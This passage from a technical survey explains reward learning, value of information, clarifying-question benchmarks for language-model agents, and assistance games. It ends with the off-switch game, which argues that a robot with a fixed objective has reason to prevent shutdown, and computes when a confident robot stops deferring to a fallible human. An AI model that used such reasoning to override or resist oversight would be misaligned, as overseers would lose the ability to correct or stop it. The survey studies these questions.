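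They illustrate the problem with two doors, one hiding gold worth 10 and the other a tiger worth −100. The demonstrator knows which is which and always opens the right one. The agent doesn't know, but it can listen first, which lowers its total by 1. A clone sees the demonstrator choose each door half the time and does the same, for an average of −45. If listening always reveals the tiger, an agent that listens first gets 9 (ignoring discounting).

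Their method has three steps.

1. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning produces a posterior over rewards. It allows for the fact that the demonstrator knew which situation they were in.
2. The designer lists the states in which the agent may explore and gives a prior for what exploring costs there. The demonstrations can't supply this, since they contain no exploration.
3. The agent computes the policy with the highest expected reward, given its uncertainty about the situation it is in.

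The exploration comes from the last two steps. The agent listens because it doesn't know where the tiger is and because the designer has told it that listening loses little reward. It gets no further evidence about rewards while it acts, so only the mean of the reward posterior affects its behaviour, as the proof above implies. The posterior separates the demonstrator's aim (the gold) from the demonstrator's actions, which the agent can't sensibly copy.

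In the experiments, the designer's prior strongly influenced the agent's behavior. The higher the prior set the value of listening, the longer the agent listened and the more often it found the gold. When the prior set the value of listening equal to that of the gold, the agent never opened a door. In a larger maze, which the agent saw as an image, it did about as well with a middle range of priors as with a hand-written reward. Without the prior, the agent began by picking a door at random.

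The designer also had to choose the scale of the rewards. If the method assumes a nearly perfect demonstrator, tiny differences in reward can explain the behaviour, but if it assumes a more error-prone one, the differences must be larger. Vuorio and colleagues therefore rescaled the inferred rewards to a range chosen in advance. They also gave the agent the correct rule for inferring its situation, but a real robot would have to learn that rule.

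### When the human has no preference to find

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) questions the assumption, made so far, that the human has a utility function for the agent to be uncertain about. Someone might be unable to say whether a route that damages the lawn is worse than one that wakes hospital patients, yet not consider them equally bad. Such preferences are called incomplete. People who compare answers for language models usually have to pick one even when they can't rank them. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person forced to choose in this way will look irrational to the agent, because they may choose differently when asked the same question again.

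Suppose, for example, that a person can compare the options in half of the questions and answers 90% of those correctly, but tosses a coin for the rest. If the agent asks every question twice, the two answers will match 82% of the time for the first kind of question and 50% for the second, or 66% overall. An agent that assumes the same reliability for every question would conclude that the person is right 78% of the time. It would then trust their clear judgments too little and treat their coin tosses as information.

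This supports letting people say that they can't choose. It gives weaker support to the claim that the agent must give up complete utility functions, because an agent could instead learn that the person is less reliable on some questions than on others. The agent could try to tell these explanations apart by making one option slightly better. If the lawn and hospital routes were equally bad and β were 0.5, shortening one by a step would raise its share of choices from 50% to 62%. If they were incomparable, the share might stay near 50%. But it would also stay there if the person were very unreliable on such questions, so choices alone may not show which explanation is right.

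Incomplete preferences can also leave the agent without a decision. A common way to represent them is as a set of utility functions, where one option is better than another only if every function agrees. If the human's own values included both A and B, neither of the courier's routes would be better, and the courier would need another rule, such as asking the human or keeping to a default.

The "non-Archimedean" part of the proposal gives some concerns absolute priority over others, so no saving in delivery time could outweigh an instruction to shut down. This removes the need to specify how much delivery time obedience is worth. However, if the agent applies the priority to expected values, even a tiny reduction in the chance of disobeying would justify abandoning every delivery.

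### Posteriors in deployed systems

There seems to be no public account of a large deployed system that keeps a posterior over utility functions and plans with it, though companies don't publish everything, so one may exist. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, optimisation in the standard method for language models relies only on reward models, and an ordinary reward model gives each answer a single score. The Bradley-Terry formula turns two scores into an estimate of how often people would choose the first answer, such as 73%, but this doesn't show whether the model has seen enough similar answers for the estimate to be reliable.

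Benavoli and colleagues make the related criticism that standard neural networks give point predictions, while a safe assistant would need to represent its uncertainty. The penalty for moving away from the reference model makes training more conservative, but it is the same whether the reward model has seen thousands of similar answers or none.

One likely reason for the gap is the amount of computation required. Brown and colleagues note that computing a posterior typically means solving a planning problem once for each candidate reward function. Once they had the posterior, their planner handled problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop, but a language model can write far more than thousands of different answers. An approximation that takes less computation is to train several reward models and treat their disagreement as uncertainty, although models trained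 on the same comparisons can all make the same mistake.

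## Choosing questions and actions for what they reveal

Averaging over a posterior makes the best use of the evidence an agent already has. An agent at the fourth level can also gather more evidence, by asking the human a question or by acting and observing the human's reaction. Both take up the human's time, so the agent has to estimate how useful an answer would be before it asks.

### What an answer is worth

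The courier thinks it 89% probable that the human objects to crossing the lawn (hypothesis A, a penalty of 10). If it doesn't ask, it crosses the lawn anyway on the new delivery, with an expected utility of −20.89. Suppose the human would answer a question about the lawn truthfully. The courier would then take the 21 paved steps if A is true and the 12 steps over the lawn if B is true. Before it hears the answer, it expects

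0.889 × (−21) + 0.111 × (−12) = −20.00

The difference, 0.89 steps, is the question's *value of information*. For any question q with possible answers y,

VOI(q) = Σ_y P(y | q)·max_a EU(a | y) − max_a EU(a)

where EU(a) is the expected utility of action a under the current posterior, and EU(a | y) is the same after hearing y. The sum on the left is the *expected posterior utility* of the question, or EPU.

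A question's value is never negative, because the agent can always ignore the answer. It is positive only if some answer would change what the agent does. "I don't mind" changes nothing, since the courier was going to cross the lawn anyway. "Keep off" makes the courier take the paving instead, which saves one step. The courier expects that answer with a probability of 89%, so the question is worth 0.89 steps. If the paved route took 23 steps, the lawn would be better under both hypotheses, and the question would have no value even though the courier would be just as unsure about the grass.

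The courier should therefore ask only if interrupting the human is less bad than taking 0.89 extra steps. If an interruption is as bad as one extra step, the courier should cross without asking. If it has ten such deliveries ahead, one answer applies to all of them and is worth 8.9 steps, so it should ask before the first. These values assume a reliable answer, and an unreliable one is worth less.

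### Good questions and good shortlists

People often find it easiest to answer by picking from a few options. The options then have two possible uses. They can be a shortlist, where the human gets whatever they pick, or a question, where the agent learns from the pick and then chooses among everything available. The *expected utility of selection* (EUS) measures how good a set S is as a shortlist, and EPU measures how good it is as a question:

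EUS(S) = Σ_x P(human picks x)·EU(x | that pick)

EPU(S) = Σ_x P(human picks x)·max_z EU(z | that pick)

EPU is never lower than EUS, because after the pick the agent can still deliver x if nothing is better.

A pair of routes can be much more useful as a question than as a shortlist. For example, the courier could ask whether the human prefers the paved route or the one over the lawn for the original walk. A reliable human's choice would settle whether A is true, so this pair reaches the full −20.00 as a question about the new delivery. But it is useless as a shortlist for that delivery, because both routes end at the wrong building.

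Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, showed that if the human always picks the option that is best for them, the best shortlist of k options is also the best question with k options. The agent then doesn't have to choose between offering good options and asking an informative question.

The proof, given in full in Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, relies on a way of improving a set. Take any set S and replace each option with what the agent would do if the human picked it. In the example, the paved walk becomes the paved delivery, and the walk over the lawn becomes the delivery over the lawn. Call the new set T(S). As a shortlist, T(S) is at least as good as S was as a question, because the human can pick the very thing the agent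 would have chosen for them, or something better. Now suppose that some set S were a better question than the best shortlist S*. Then

EUS(T(S)) ≥ EPU(S) > EPU(S*) ≥ EUS(S*)

and T(S) would be a better shortlist than S*, which is a contradiction.

Showing the options with the highest expected utility is therefore usually a mistake. If there were a second 12-step route across the lawn, the courier's two best options would both cross the grass, and the human's choice between them would reveal nothing about how they feel about crossing it. Offering one lawn route and the paved route is better for both the human and the courier's learning.

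The result also saves computation, since shortlists are easier to optimise than questions. Viappiani and Boutilier (2011), in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, timed the search on 506 products. Finding the best set took two weeks with exact computation of EPU and two days with exact computation of EUS. Applying T repeatedly until the set stopped improving took 0.05 seconds. This method can stop too early, for instance if it starts with a single option that is already the best guess, so the starting set matters.

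The theorem applies only to choosing a single question, and the best first question in a planned series may be a different one. If people choose by the Boltzmann rule, the best shortlist is only close to the best question. With two options, a human who chooses this way loses at most 0.28/β on average through mistakes, which is 0.56 steps when β = 0.5. Viappiani and Boutilier also acknowledge that people often form their preferences while choosing. In that case the agent's question partly shapes the answer, an effect the theory does not include.

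### Showing a behaviour to learn from the reaction

Akrour and colleagues proposed APRIL for tasks that nobody can demonstrate, such as swarm robotics. It applies the same criterion to a robot's behaviour. One option is always the best behaviour so far, and the robot chooses what to compare it with.

1. The robot performs a behaviour. It summarises it as the share of time spent in each of a number of situations, which it defines by grouping its own sensor and motor readings.
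2. The human says whether this was better than the best behaviour so far.
3. The robot updates its set of possible utility functions. Each is a list of weights w, one for each situation, and the robot keeps those that agree with the comparisons. This is a crude posterior, in which a function either survives or drops out.
4. The robot searches for the policy with the highest EUS and performs it next.

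If u describes a candidate behaviour and u_best the best one so far, then

EUS(u) = average over the surviving w of max(w·u, w·u_best)

Because EUS takes a maximum, the robot is willing to try options that the human will probably reject. Suppose the courier has shown the paved delivery and is 99% sure that the human objects to crossing the lawn. Crossing it has an expected utility of −21.9, worse than the paving's −21. But the human can reject it in favor of the paving, so its EUS is 0.99 × (−21) + 0.01 × (−12) = −20.91. A longer paved route has an EUS of only −21, since nobody would prefer it. The courier therefore shows the lawn route next. The formula leaves out the damage to the grass from demonstrating the route, so this courier would do better to draw it on a map.

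Averaging over all the surviving weights takes too much computation when there are many of them. APRIL instead uses two lists of weights, one for each answer the human could give. Each list is the centre of the largest ball that fits among the utility functions consistent with that answer. The robot also uses the size of each ball to estimate how probable that answer is. In artificial tests with 10 to 100 dimensions, the approximation worked well, though it got gradually worse as the number of dimensions grew. The exact criterion's guarantees do not apply to the approximation.

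Akrour and colleagues tested APRIL on two standard problems, with neural networks as policies and a program in place of the human.

| | Cancer treatment | Mountain car |
|---|---|---|
| What the policy sets | A drug dose for each of 12 months | The car's acceleration |
| Numbers to learn in the policy | 397 | 37 |
| What the simulated human prefers | A lower sum of tumour size and toxicity at the end | Reaching the top of the hill sooner, or getting closer to it |
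| Rounds that inverse reinforcement learning needed | 2 | 7 on average |
| Comparisons before APRIL caught up | 15 | 15 |

Inverse reinforcement learning was faster, but it started with an expert's demonstration, while APRIL received one yes-or-no answer per round. Fifteen such answers can distinguish at most 2¹⁵ (32,768) cases, which is very little information for setting 397 numbers. A general-purpose optimiser did not catch up on either problem in the rounds allowed.

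These results show that well-chosen comparisons can replace a demonstration. Learning from a real person might take more than 15 comparisons, because the simulated human never made a mistake and judged every attempt by a simple measure.

### Reducing uncertainty

Computing EPU requires solving a planning problem for every possible answer to every possible question. Many researchers have instead had the agent ask the question from which it will learn the most about the utility function, regardless of how it will use that knowledge.

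Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, choose the comparison that is expected to rule out the largest volume of possible reward functions. In a driving simulation, this learned the desired reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions. But Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, found a flaw in the criterion. For two options, the expected volume removed is

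1 − P(first)² − P(second)²

where the probabilities are the agent's predictions of the answer. This is highest, at 0.5, when the agent expects each answer with a probability of 50%. Two identical options meet that condition perfectly, although the answer would say nothing. Bıyık and colleagues suggest that the method works in practice because the optimiser usually fails to find this useless best solution. It can still produce questions that are very hard to answer. If a robot wants to know how fast to move and any speed up to 10 metres per second is equally likely, it asks the user to choose between 4.9 and 5.1.

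Their alternative is *information gain*, which measures how much the agent expects its uncertainty to fall. They write it as a difference:

information gain = (agent's uncertainty about the answer) − (human's own uncertainty about the answer)

Uncertainty is measured in bits, and an even chance between two answers is 1 bit. The second term is averaged over the possible utility functions and penalises questions the human would answer almost at random.

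The courier's original walk shows the difference. A starts with a probability of 50%. With β = 0.5, the human picks the paving with a probability of 95.3% under A and 11.9% under B.

| Question | Volume removed | Agent's uncertainty | Human's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paving or lawn? | 0.497 | 0.996 bits | 0.401 bits | 0.595 bits |
| Two identical paved routes | 0.500 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |

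Volume removal slightly favours the useless question, while information gain correctly gives it a value of zero.

In simulations with 100 random reward functions and four tasks, including driving and reaching with a robot arm, choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning than volume removal on every task. Bıyık and colleagues then asked 30 questions, half from each method, of 15 people using simulations and 12 watching a real robot. People rated the information-gain questions as easier on every task. On the two tasks where they also saw the final behaviours, they preferred those learned from information gain. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), which combines such questions with demonstrations, reports that allowing an "about equal" answer helps volume removal a lot, but that it still does worse than information gain.

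Bıyık and colleagues also give a rule for when to stop. The robot subtracts the cost of each question from its information gain, and stops when the result is negative for every question. This rule is simple and provably optimal for their criterion, but the designer has to state the cost of the human's time in bits. In their experiments, they set this cost by tuning a constant on simulated users. The value of information needs no such conversion, because the courier's benefit and cost are both measured in steps.

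### Improving the decision

The value of a bit of information varies. The table shows how uncertain the courier is about the lawn and how much a reliable answer is worth on the new delivery. The uncertainty is also the information gained from that answer.

| Probability of A | Choice without asking | Uncertainty | Value of a reliable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Lawn | 1.00 bits | 0.50 steps |
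| 88.9% | Lawn | 0.50 bits | 0.89 steps |
| 90% | Either | 0.47 bits | 0.90 steps |
| 98.5% | Paving | 0.11 bits | 0.14 steps |

Information gain is highest at 50%, where the courier is most uncertain, but the answer is worth most at 90%, where the two routes are equally good on average. With a second unknown, the two measures can rank questions in opposite orders. Suppose the courier also has no idea whether the human minds it crossing a market square, but no sensible route goes near the square. Asking about the square gains 1 bit but is worth nothing, while asking about the lawn gains half a bit and is worth 0.89 steps.

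*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example. A robot collects food for a human whose tastes it doesn't know, and it can take only four steps. Only two routes could be the best. Both pick up the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. A method that tries to learn all the rewards equally well would ask about all four.

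IDRL looks for this kind of question automatically. It draws several reward functions from the posterior and computes a good policy for each. It then finds the two policies whose difference in value is most uncertain, and asks the question whose answer will be most informative about that difference. This is a compromise between the two aims because it still measures information, but only about a choice the agent might have to make.

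The gain can be large. In one set of simulations, a robot asked for 20 ratings and then had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. The numbers are the reward it lost compared with the best policy.

| How the robot chose its questions | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| To reduce uncertainty about rewards | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, with candidate policies computed only once | 7.6 | 12 |

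In the corridor task, choosing questions to reduce uncertainty did no better than choosing them at random, because it spread the questions along the whole corridor. IDRL started with clips from near the robot's starting position and asked about clips from farther along as the robot learned to move. It ended up with a better policy, though not necessarily a more accurate estimate of the rewards overall. It also needed about 40 hours of computation, compared with two or three for the other methods. Its advantage was small in a simple driving task and varied across standard walking and balancing tasks, with random questions doing better in a few. All the feedback was simulated.

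An agent has the most reason to reduce its uncertainty when it doesn't know what it will have to do next. An answer about the market square will be useful if the courier's rounds include the square next month. Lindner and colleagues concede that a reward model learned for one environment may generalise poorly to others. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) proposes a compromise in which the designer specifies which differences between reward functions matter, such as whether they rank behaviours differently, and can include the settings where the robot will work. The robot then asks only about those differences.

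*Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) describes an approach that guards against the worst case. The agent shows two behaviours, each ideal for some user, chosen so that settling on one when the user wanted the other would be as bad as possible. This takes less computation because the agent doesn't have to work through the possible answers first, and such different behaviours are easy to tell apart. For the courier, this again means asking the human to choose between the paving and the lawn.

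### Asking for the next action

An agent can also ask for help without any utility function. In Confidence-Based Autonomy, which Chernova and Veloso (2014) describe in *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, a behavioural clone decides at each step whether to act or to ask for a demonstration. It acts alone only if it passes two tests:

- The current state is close enough to one in the recorded demonstrations. The limit is three times the average distance between a recorded state and its nearest neighbour.
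- The clone's confidence in its chosen action is above a threshold, which the method calculates from the data.

The first test detects unfamiliar states, and the second detects ambiguous ones, where similar recorded states led to different actions. Confidence alone would not be enough because, if the recorded states form a ring, many classifiers are most confident in the empty middle, far from any recorded state.

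The agent starts with no data and thresholds it can't pass, so at first the human makes every decision. Whenever it asks the human what to do, it pauses but keeps observing, and if the situation changes to one it can handle, it carries on by itself. Otherwise, it adds the human's action to its data, retrains, and recalculates the thresholds. It asks less often as the data grow, and the human can stop once the agent does the whole task without help.

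The agent doesn't ask for help when it is confident but wrong, so these mistakes need a second mechanism. When the human sees the agent make a mistake, they give the action it should have taken, and this becomes new training data. In a simulated driving task, Chernova and Veloso found that the agent needed fewer demonstrations when it chose when to get them than when the human chose. Adding corrections gave the best overall performance. DAgger also collects labels in the states the agent reaches, but it asks for one in every state, which takes much more of the human's time.

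Low confidence is a poor guide to the value of an answer, though. If people walk round a tree on the left half the time and on the right the other half, the clone will always be unsure which way to go and may keep asking, although both ways are equally good. An agent with a utility function could work out that the answer makes no difference. Conversely, a clone that asks only when its confidence is below 90% won't ask when it is 95% sure of its action, whether the other 5% would mean a wasted step or a collision.

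### Training language models to ask

A language model can ask questions in ordinary words, so nobody has to prepare a list of options. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had a model interview people about what they wanted before it made decisions for them. They tested this on recommending articles, predicting moral judgments, and specifying which email addresses a form should accept. The interviews were often more informative than instructions people wrote themselves or examples they labelled, and people said the interviews took less effort. The model was off the shelf and had only been prompted to ask questions, so it didn't calculate a posterior or the value of an answer.

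Ordinary training gives a model little reason to ask questions. When people compare single replies, a confident guess at what the user meant can look more helpful than a question, whose benefit comes only later in the conversation. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) simulates how a conversation might continue after each possible reply and rewards the reply for how well the whole conversation goes, including how much effort it takes the user. This is a rough version of expected posterior utility, with simulated conversations in place of the sum over answers. In a study with 201 people, user satisfaction rose by 17.6% and the time people spent fell by 10.4%. The quality of the training depends on how closely the simulated users resemble real ones.

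A good question is also wasted if the model doesn't learn properly from the answer. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested this with repeated choices between flights. The model had to infer from a user's earlier choices how much they cared about features such as price and number of stops. Off-the-shelf models improved much less over the rounds than Bayes' rule would allow. They did better after being fine-tuned to copy the guesses of a program that applied Bayes' rule, and the improvement carried over to other recommendation tasks.

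This worked better than fine-tuning on the correct answers, even though the program's early guesses were often wrong. A plausible reason is that its guesses show what the evidence so far supports, whereas the correct answer in the first round depends on preferences the model can't yet infer. The method is behavioural cloning, with a fourth-level agent as the demonstrator.

### Do agents ask when instructions are incomplete?

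In 2026, several groups measured how agents built on language models respond to missing information. They usually took a task with complete instructions, removed some of the information, and gave the agent a way to ask for it.

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) ran three models through 100 sessions each on office tasks with missing information.

| Model | Sessions with at least one question | Average point of the first question |
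|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the way through |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – |

All three models had the same tool for asking questions, so the differences come from their tendencies. Newer models from the same developers may behave differently. The timing is striking because a question usually loses value as work proceeds. Once the courier is on the grass, it has incurred the penalty under A, and going back would only add steps. An answer about the lawn was worth 0.89 steps at the start and is now worth nothing for this delivery. However, some questions can only come up late, when the agent discovers a problem nobody could have foreseen.

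Asking few questions can be reasonable, since the agent may be able to find the missing detail or do without it. *LHAW* (2026), which supplied the tasks for that experiment, measures this by comparing how much performance drops when information is missing with how much the agent recovers by asking. It then divides the improvement by the number of questions. This estimates the value of information from actual outcomes, without needing a posterior. *LHAW* also varies how burdensome the agent believes a question to be, which tests whether it weighs that burden when deciding to ask.

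*AM-Bench* (2026) tests different kinds of missing information separately. Each of its 48 tasks has one version with complete instructions and six in which the goal, the context or a constraint is either ambiguous or absent. It also varies the harness, the software that gives the model its context and runs its tools. The same change of harness made one model more successful and another less so, so a model's results in one harness may be a poor guide to its results in another. *ClarEval* (2026) tests eleven coding agents on short programming problems altered in similar ways. Its simulated users sometimes give partial answers or introduce a new ambiguity, so a single question may not be enough.

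Other tests score only whether the agent notices that information is missing. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) removes words such as "black" or "leather" from shopping requests, or the object or destination from household instructions. It then checks whether the agent asks for clarification on the altered tasks and not on the others. This measures detection cleanly, but it can reward questions that aren't worth asking. If only one bag in the shop is within the user's budget, an agent that asks what colour they want is marked correct, although it will buy the same bag whatever they answer.

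## When human and agent act together

People who know that a machine is learning from them often do more than answer its questions. They exaggerate a movement to make it clear, or do part of the job and expect the machine to do the rest. An agent that interprets this behaviour as ordinary work can draw the wrong conclusion.

### The assistance game

Assistance games model the human and the agent together. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) defined them in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and called them by that name, usually shortened to CIRL. They raised two objections to the simpler plan of having a robot watch a person, infer the person's reward function and adopt it. First, a robot that watched someone get coffee every morning might learn to seek coffee for itself. Second, inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts as if the robot were not there,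 which leaves no room for the person to teach it.

The game has two players, a human and a robot, and the following parts:

- The world has states s. In each state, the human takes an action a_H and the robot an action a_R, and each sees what the other did.
- Both players receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). The parameter θ stands for what the human wants.
- The human knows θ. The robot starts with only a prior over θ, and the human knows that prior too.

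Each player tries to maximise the expected sum of the shared rewards, so a robot that learns that the human wants coffee brings the human a cup. Both players gain when the human teaches and the robot learns, although the reward includes no term for teaching or learning. Fern and colleagues published a related "hidden-goal" model in 2014, but it treats the human as part of the environment, so the human has no reason to teach.

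Two-player problems with private information are usually extremely hard to solve, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this one reduces to a problem with a single decision-maker. The decision-maker is an imaginary coordinator who sees everything that both players see but does not know θ. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule, such as "cross the lawn if the penalty is below 9, otherwise take the paving". The human applies the rule to the true θ. The coordinator's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of one agent that can't see the whole state. Only θ is hidden, so the robot's current posterior is all it needs to remember about the past.

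The reduced problem can still be very large, because the coordinator chooses among rules. With 2 routes and 3 possible penalties there are 2³ = 8 rules for the human, but with 10 routes and 100 penalties there are 10¹⁰⁰. The solution also assumes that the players can agree on their policies in advance, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave open how a real person and robot would reach that agreement.

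### Why a good performance can be a poor lesson

In the courier example, the human may do better by taking the worse route. Suppose the courier thinks the penalty for crossing the lawn is equally likely to be 0, 6 or 20, and the true penalty is 6. On the human's own walk, the paving costs 12 and the lawn costs 8 + 6 = 14, so someone who only wants to get there takes the paving. A courier that assumes the human only wants to get there rules out 0, leaving 6 and 20, which average 13. On its new delivery, the paving costs 21 and it expects the lawn to cost 12 + 13 = 25, so it stays on the paving, even though crossing would really have cost 12 + 6 = 18.

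If the human crosses the lawn instead, they lose 2 on their own walk. The courier concludes that the penalty is 0, crosses the lawn on its delivery, and saves 3. With ten such deliveries ahead, the human gives up 2 to save 30.

However, the courier now has a false belief about the penalty. It would cross the lawn even on a trip where crossing saves only 2 steps, for a net loss of 4. A courier that expected to be taught would infer that the human would have crossed whether the penalty was 0 or 6. It would therefore estimate the average penalty at 3 and stay on the paving for the shorter trip, while still crossing on the longer delivery.

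Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general point with a game in which a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. At θ = 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so a person acting alone would make two staples. If the human does this in the game, the robot makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 and 0.55), although a person acting alone would do so only at exactly 0.5.

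They also ran an experiment on a simulated grid with several areas of high or low reward. A simulated human steered the robot for the first half of the time, and the robot used maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning to infer the rewards. Then it drove itself. An expert demonstration went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. An instructive demonstration chose the path τ that maximised

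θ·φ(τ) − η·‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) contains the path's feature totals, and φ_θ contains the totals that a robot should see if θ is true. The weight η sets how much reward the human gives up to be clear. In the paper's illustrated example, this path visited both areas of high reward. The table gives averages over 500 random reward functions.

| | 3 features | 10 features |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's lost reward after an expert demonstration | 11.3 | 16.1 |
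| Robot's lost reward after an instructive demonstration | 0.2 | 4.3 |
| Squared error in the weights after an expert demonstration | 9.7 | 15.3 |
| Squared error in the weights after an instructive demonstration | 1.0 | 13.3 |

With ten features, instruction hardly improved the robot's estimate of the weights, but it cut the reward the robot lost to about a quarter. As with well-chosen questions, the robot benefited from learning the rewards that affected its decisions. The figures don't include the reward the human gave up while demonstrating. The simulated teacher also knew which learning algorithm the robot used, which few people teaching a robot would know.

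An earlier paper, Woodward and Wood's *Learning from Humans as an I-POMDP* (2012), proposed modelling the teacher as a separate agent. The robot would track its own beliefs about the task, what it believes the teacher believes, and what the teacher believes about the robot. Woodward and Wood expected this to produce useful conversation without anyone programming it. For example, the robot might interrupt to tell the teacher that it understands one step but is unsure of another, or correct a misunderstanding about what it had asked. They reported no results, and noted that the computation grows exponentially with the depth of these nested beliefs. They also left open what the robot should maximise. In their first trials, they had used the robot's certainty about the task, whereas in an assistance game certainty is useful only if it improves the human's outcome.

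### Expecting to be taught

Researchers disagree about whether a robot should assume that people are teaching it. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) argue that a robot can become impossible to correct if it doesn't make this assumption. In their example, a small structure needs two more blocks. The human adds the first and the robot adds the second. One design needs both blocks at the side, while the other needs one at the side and one on top, added in either order.

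Take a robot that gives the side-only design a prior of 20%. If the human puts a block at the side, a person acting alone would do that every time for the side-only design and half the time for the mixed one, so

P(side-only | side) = 1 × 0.2 / (1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.33

The robot still thinks the mixed design is more likely, so it puts its block on top. If the human starts on top, the robot puts its block at the side. Either way the robot completes the mixed design, and a human who wants the other design can't prevent it. This happens whenever the prior is below one third, no matter how rational the robot believes the human is.

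A human who understands this robot would start on top whenever they wanted the mixed design, since that leaves no doubt. If the human starts at the side instead, they must want the side-only design. A robot that expects this reasoning identifies the right design in both cases, whatever its prior, and the human loses nothing by signalling. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning gives the best possible result in every game where the human can signal without loss in this way, and their algorithm computes it quickly.

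The proof assumes a human who reasons almost perfectly, and the paper does not test it on people. Its example can be used to work out how often the robot errs when the assumption is wrong. A human who wants the mixed design but isn't teaching starts at the side half the time, and the robot that expects teaching misinterprets this. If the mixed design is wanted 80% of the time, that robot builds the wrong thing in 40% of cases, compared with 20% for the robot that assumes no teaching. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer this kind of worry by pointing out that their robot responds more to what the human does, which gives the human more control. That helps people who notice how the robot responds and adapt to it.

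Repeated interaction might let the two sides work out a convention. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a human who sees a hidden state of the world and an assistant that sees only the human's actions. They compare the pair's total reward with that of the best joint policy in hindsight, in which both would act on the hidden state. Their algorithms guarantee about 63% (1 − 1/e) of that policy's reward, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds, so the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If both sides share a string of random numbers, the shortfall grows more slowly, at about the square root of T. The human has to follow an algorithm as well, so the guarantee doesn't extend to an untrained user.

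### Learning while acting

If the human's way of behaving is fixed and known, the human can be treated as part of the environment again, and the robot again faces a POMDP. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah, Freire and colleagues, 2020) uses this simpler setting to compare an assistant, which can learn and act at any time, with an agent that first learns a reward function and then acts on it. The second approach is a special case of assistance in which learning is confined to an opening phase.

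The assistant can start on parts of a task that don't depend on the human's answer. Suppose the courier's two routes to its new destination share their first 5 steps, and the human will be in a meeting for that long. An agent that must finish learning before it moves can wait, which adds 5 steps, or go without asking, at an expected cost of 20.89. An assistant walks the shared stretch and asks when it reaches the lawn, at an expected cost of 20.00. To find this plan, the courier has to account for a future answer when it plans.

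An assistant can also choose its questions based on what it has to do next, and can learn from the human's ordinary work as well as from deliberate feedback. For example, a kitchen robot that sees someone get out a pie dish can infer that they are probably making a pie.

The argument is strongest against a strict separation of the two phases. Developers of language models already relax this separation by collecting new comparisons between the updated model's answers, and an engineer could write "start on the shared stretch" as a rule. With assistance, the behaviour comes out of the calculation, even in situations no engineer listed. But the calculation is much harder and needs a model of how the human will act throughout the task. It also treats θ as fixed, which removes any reason to steer the human towards easier goals but doesn't account for a person who changes their mind halfway through.

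### The off-switch game

Much of the interest in assistance games comes from their possible use in controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. Stuart Russell, one of the four researchers behind CIRL, argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that these games could form the core of a solution. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by the same four researchers, made the basic argument. A robot with a fixed objective has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the objective while it is off, but a robot that is unsure of the objective may have a reason to let people do so.

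The robot can carry out an action, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A human who knows the action's value and always decides correctly would allow it only when it is worth +10, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

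If U is the action's unknown utility, waiting for a perfect human beats the robot's best alternative by

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This is the value of information from the human's decision, and it is zero if the robot is already certain whether U is positive.

If the human makes the wrong decision 20% of the time, waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2, so the robot should still wait. The result depends on these probabilities.

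| Robot's probability that the action is good | Act at once | Switch off | Wait for a perfect human | Wait for a human who errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −11 | 0 | 3 | −0.4 |
| 0.6 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 7.4 |

At a probability of 0.95, the robot does better by acting at once than by waiting for the fallible human, so it stops deferring. With this human, it should wait only while its probability is between about 0.33 and 0.89. At 0.95, it would wait only for someone who errs less than about 9.5% of the time. A more confident robot therefore needs a more reliable human before it will defer.

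### When deference ends

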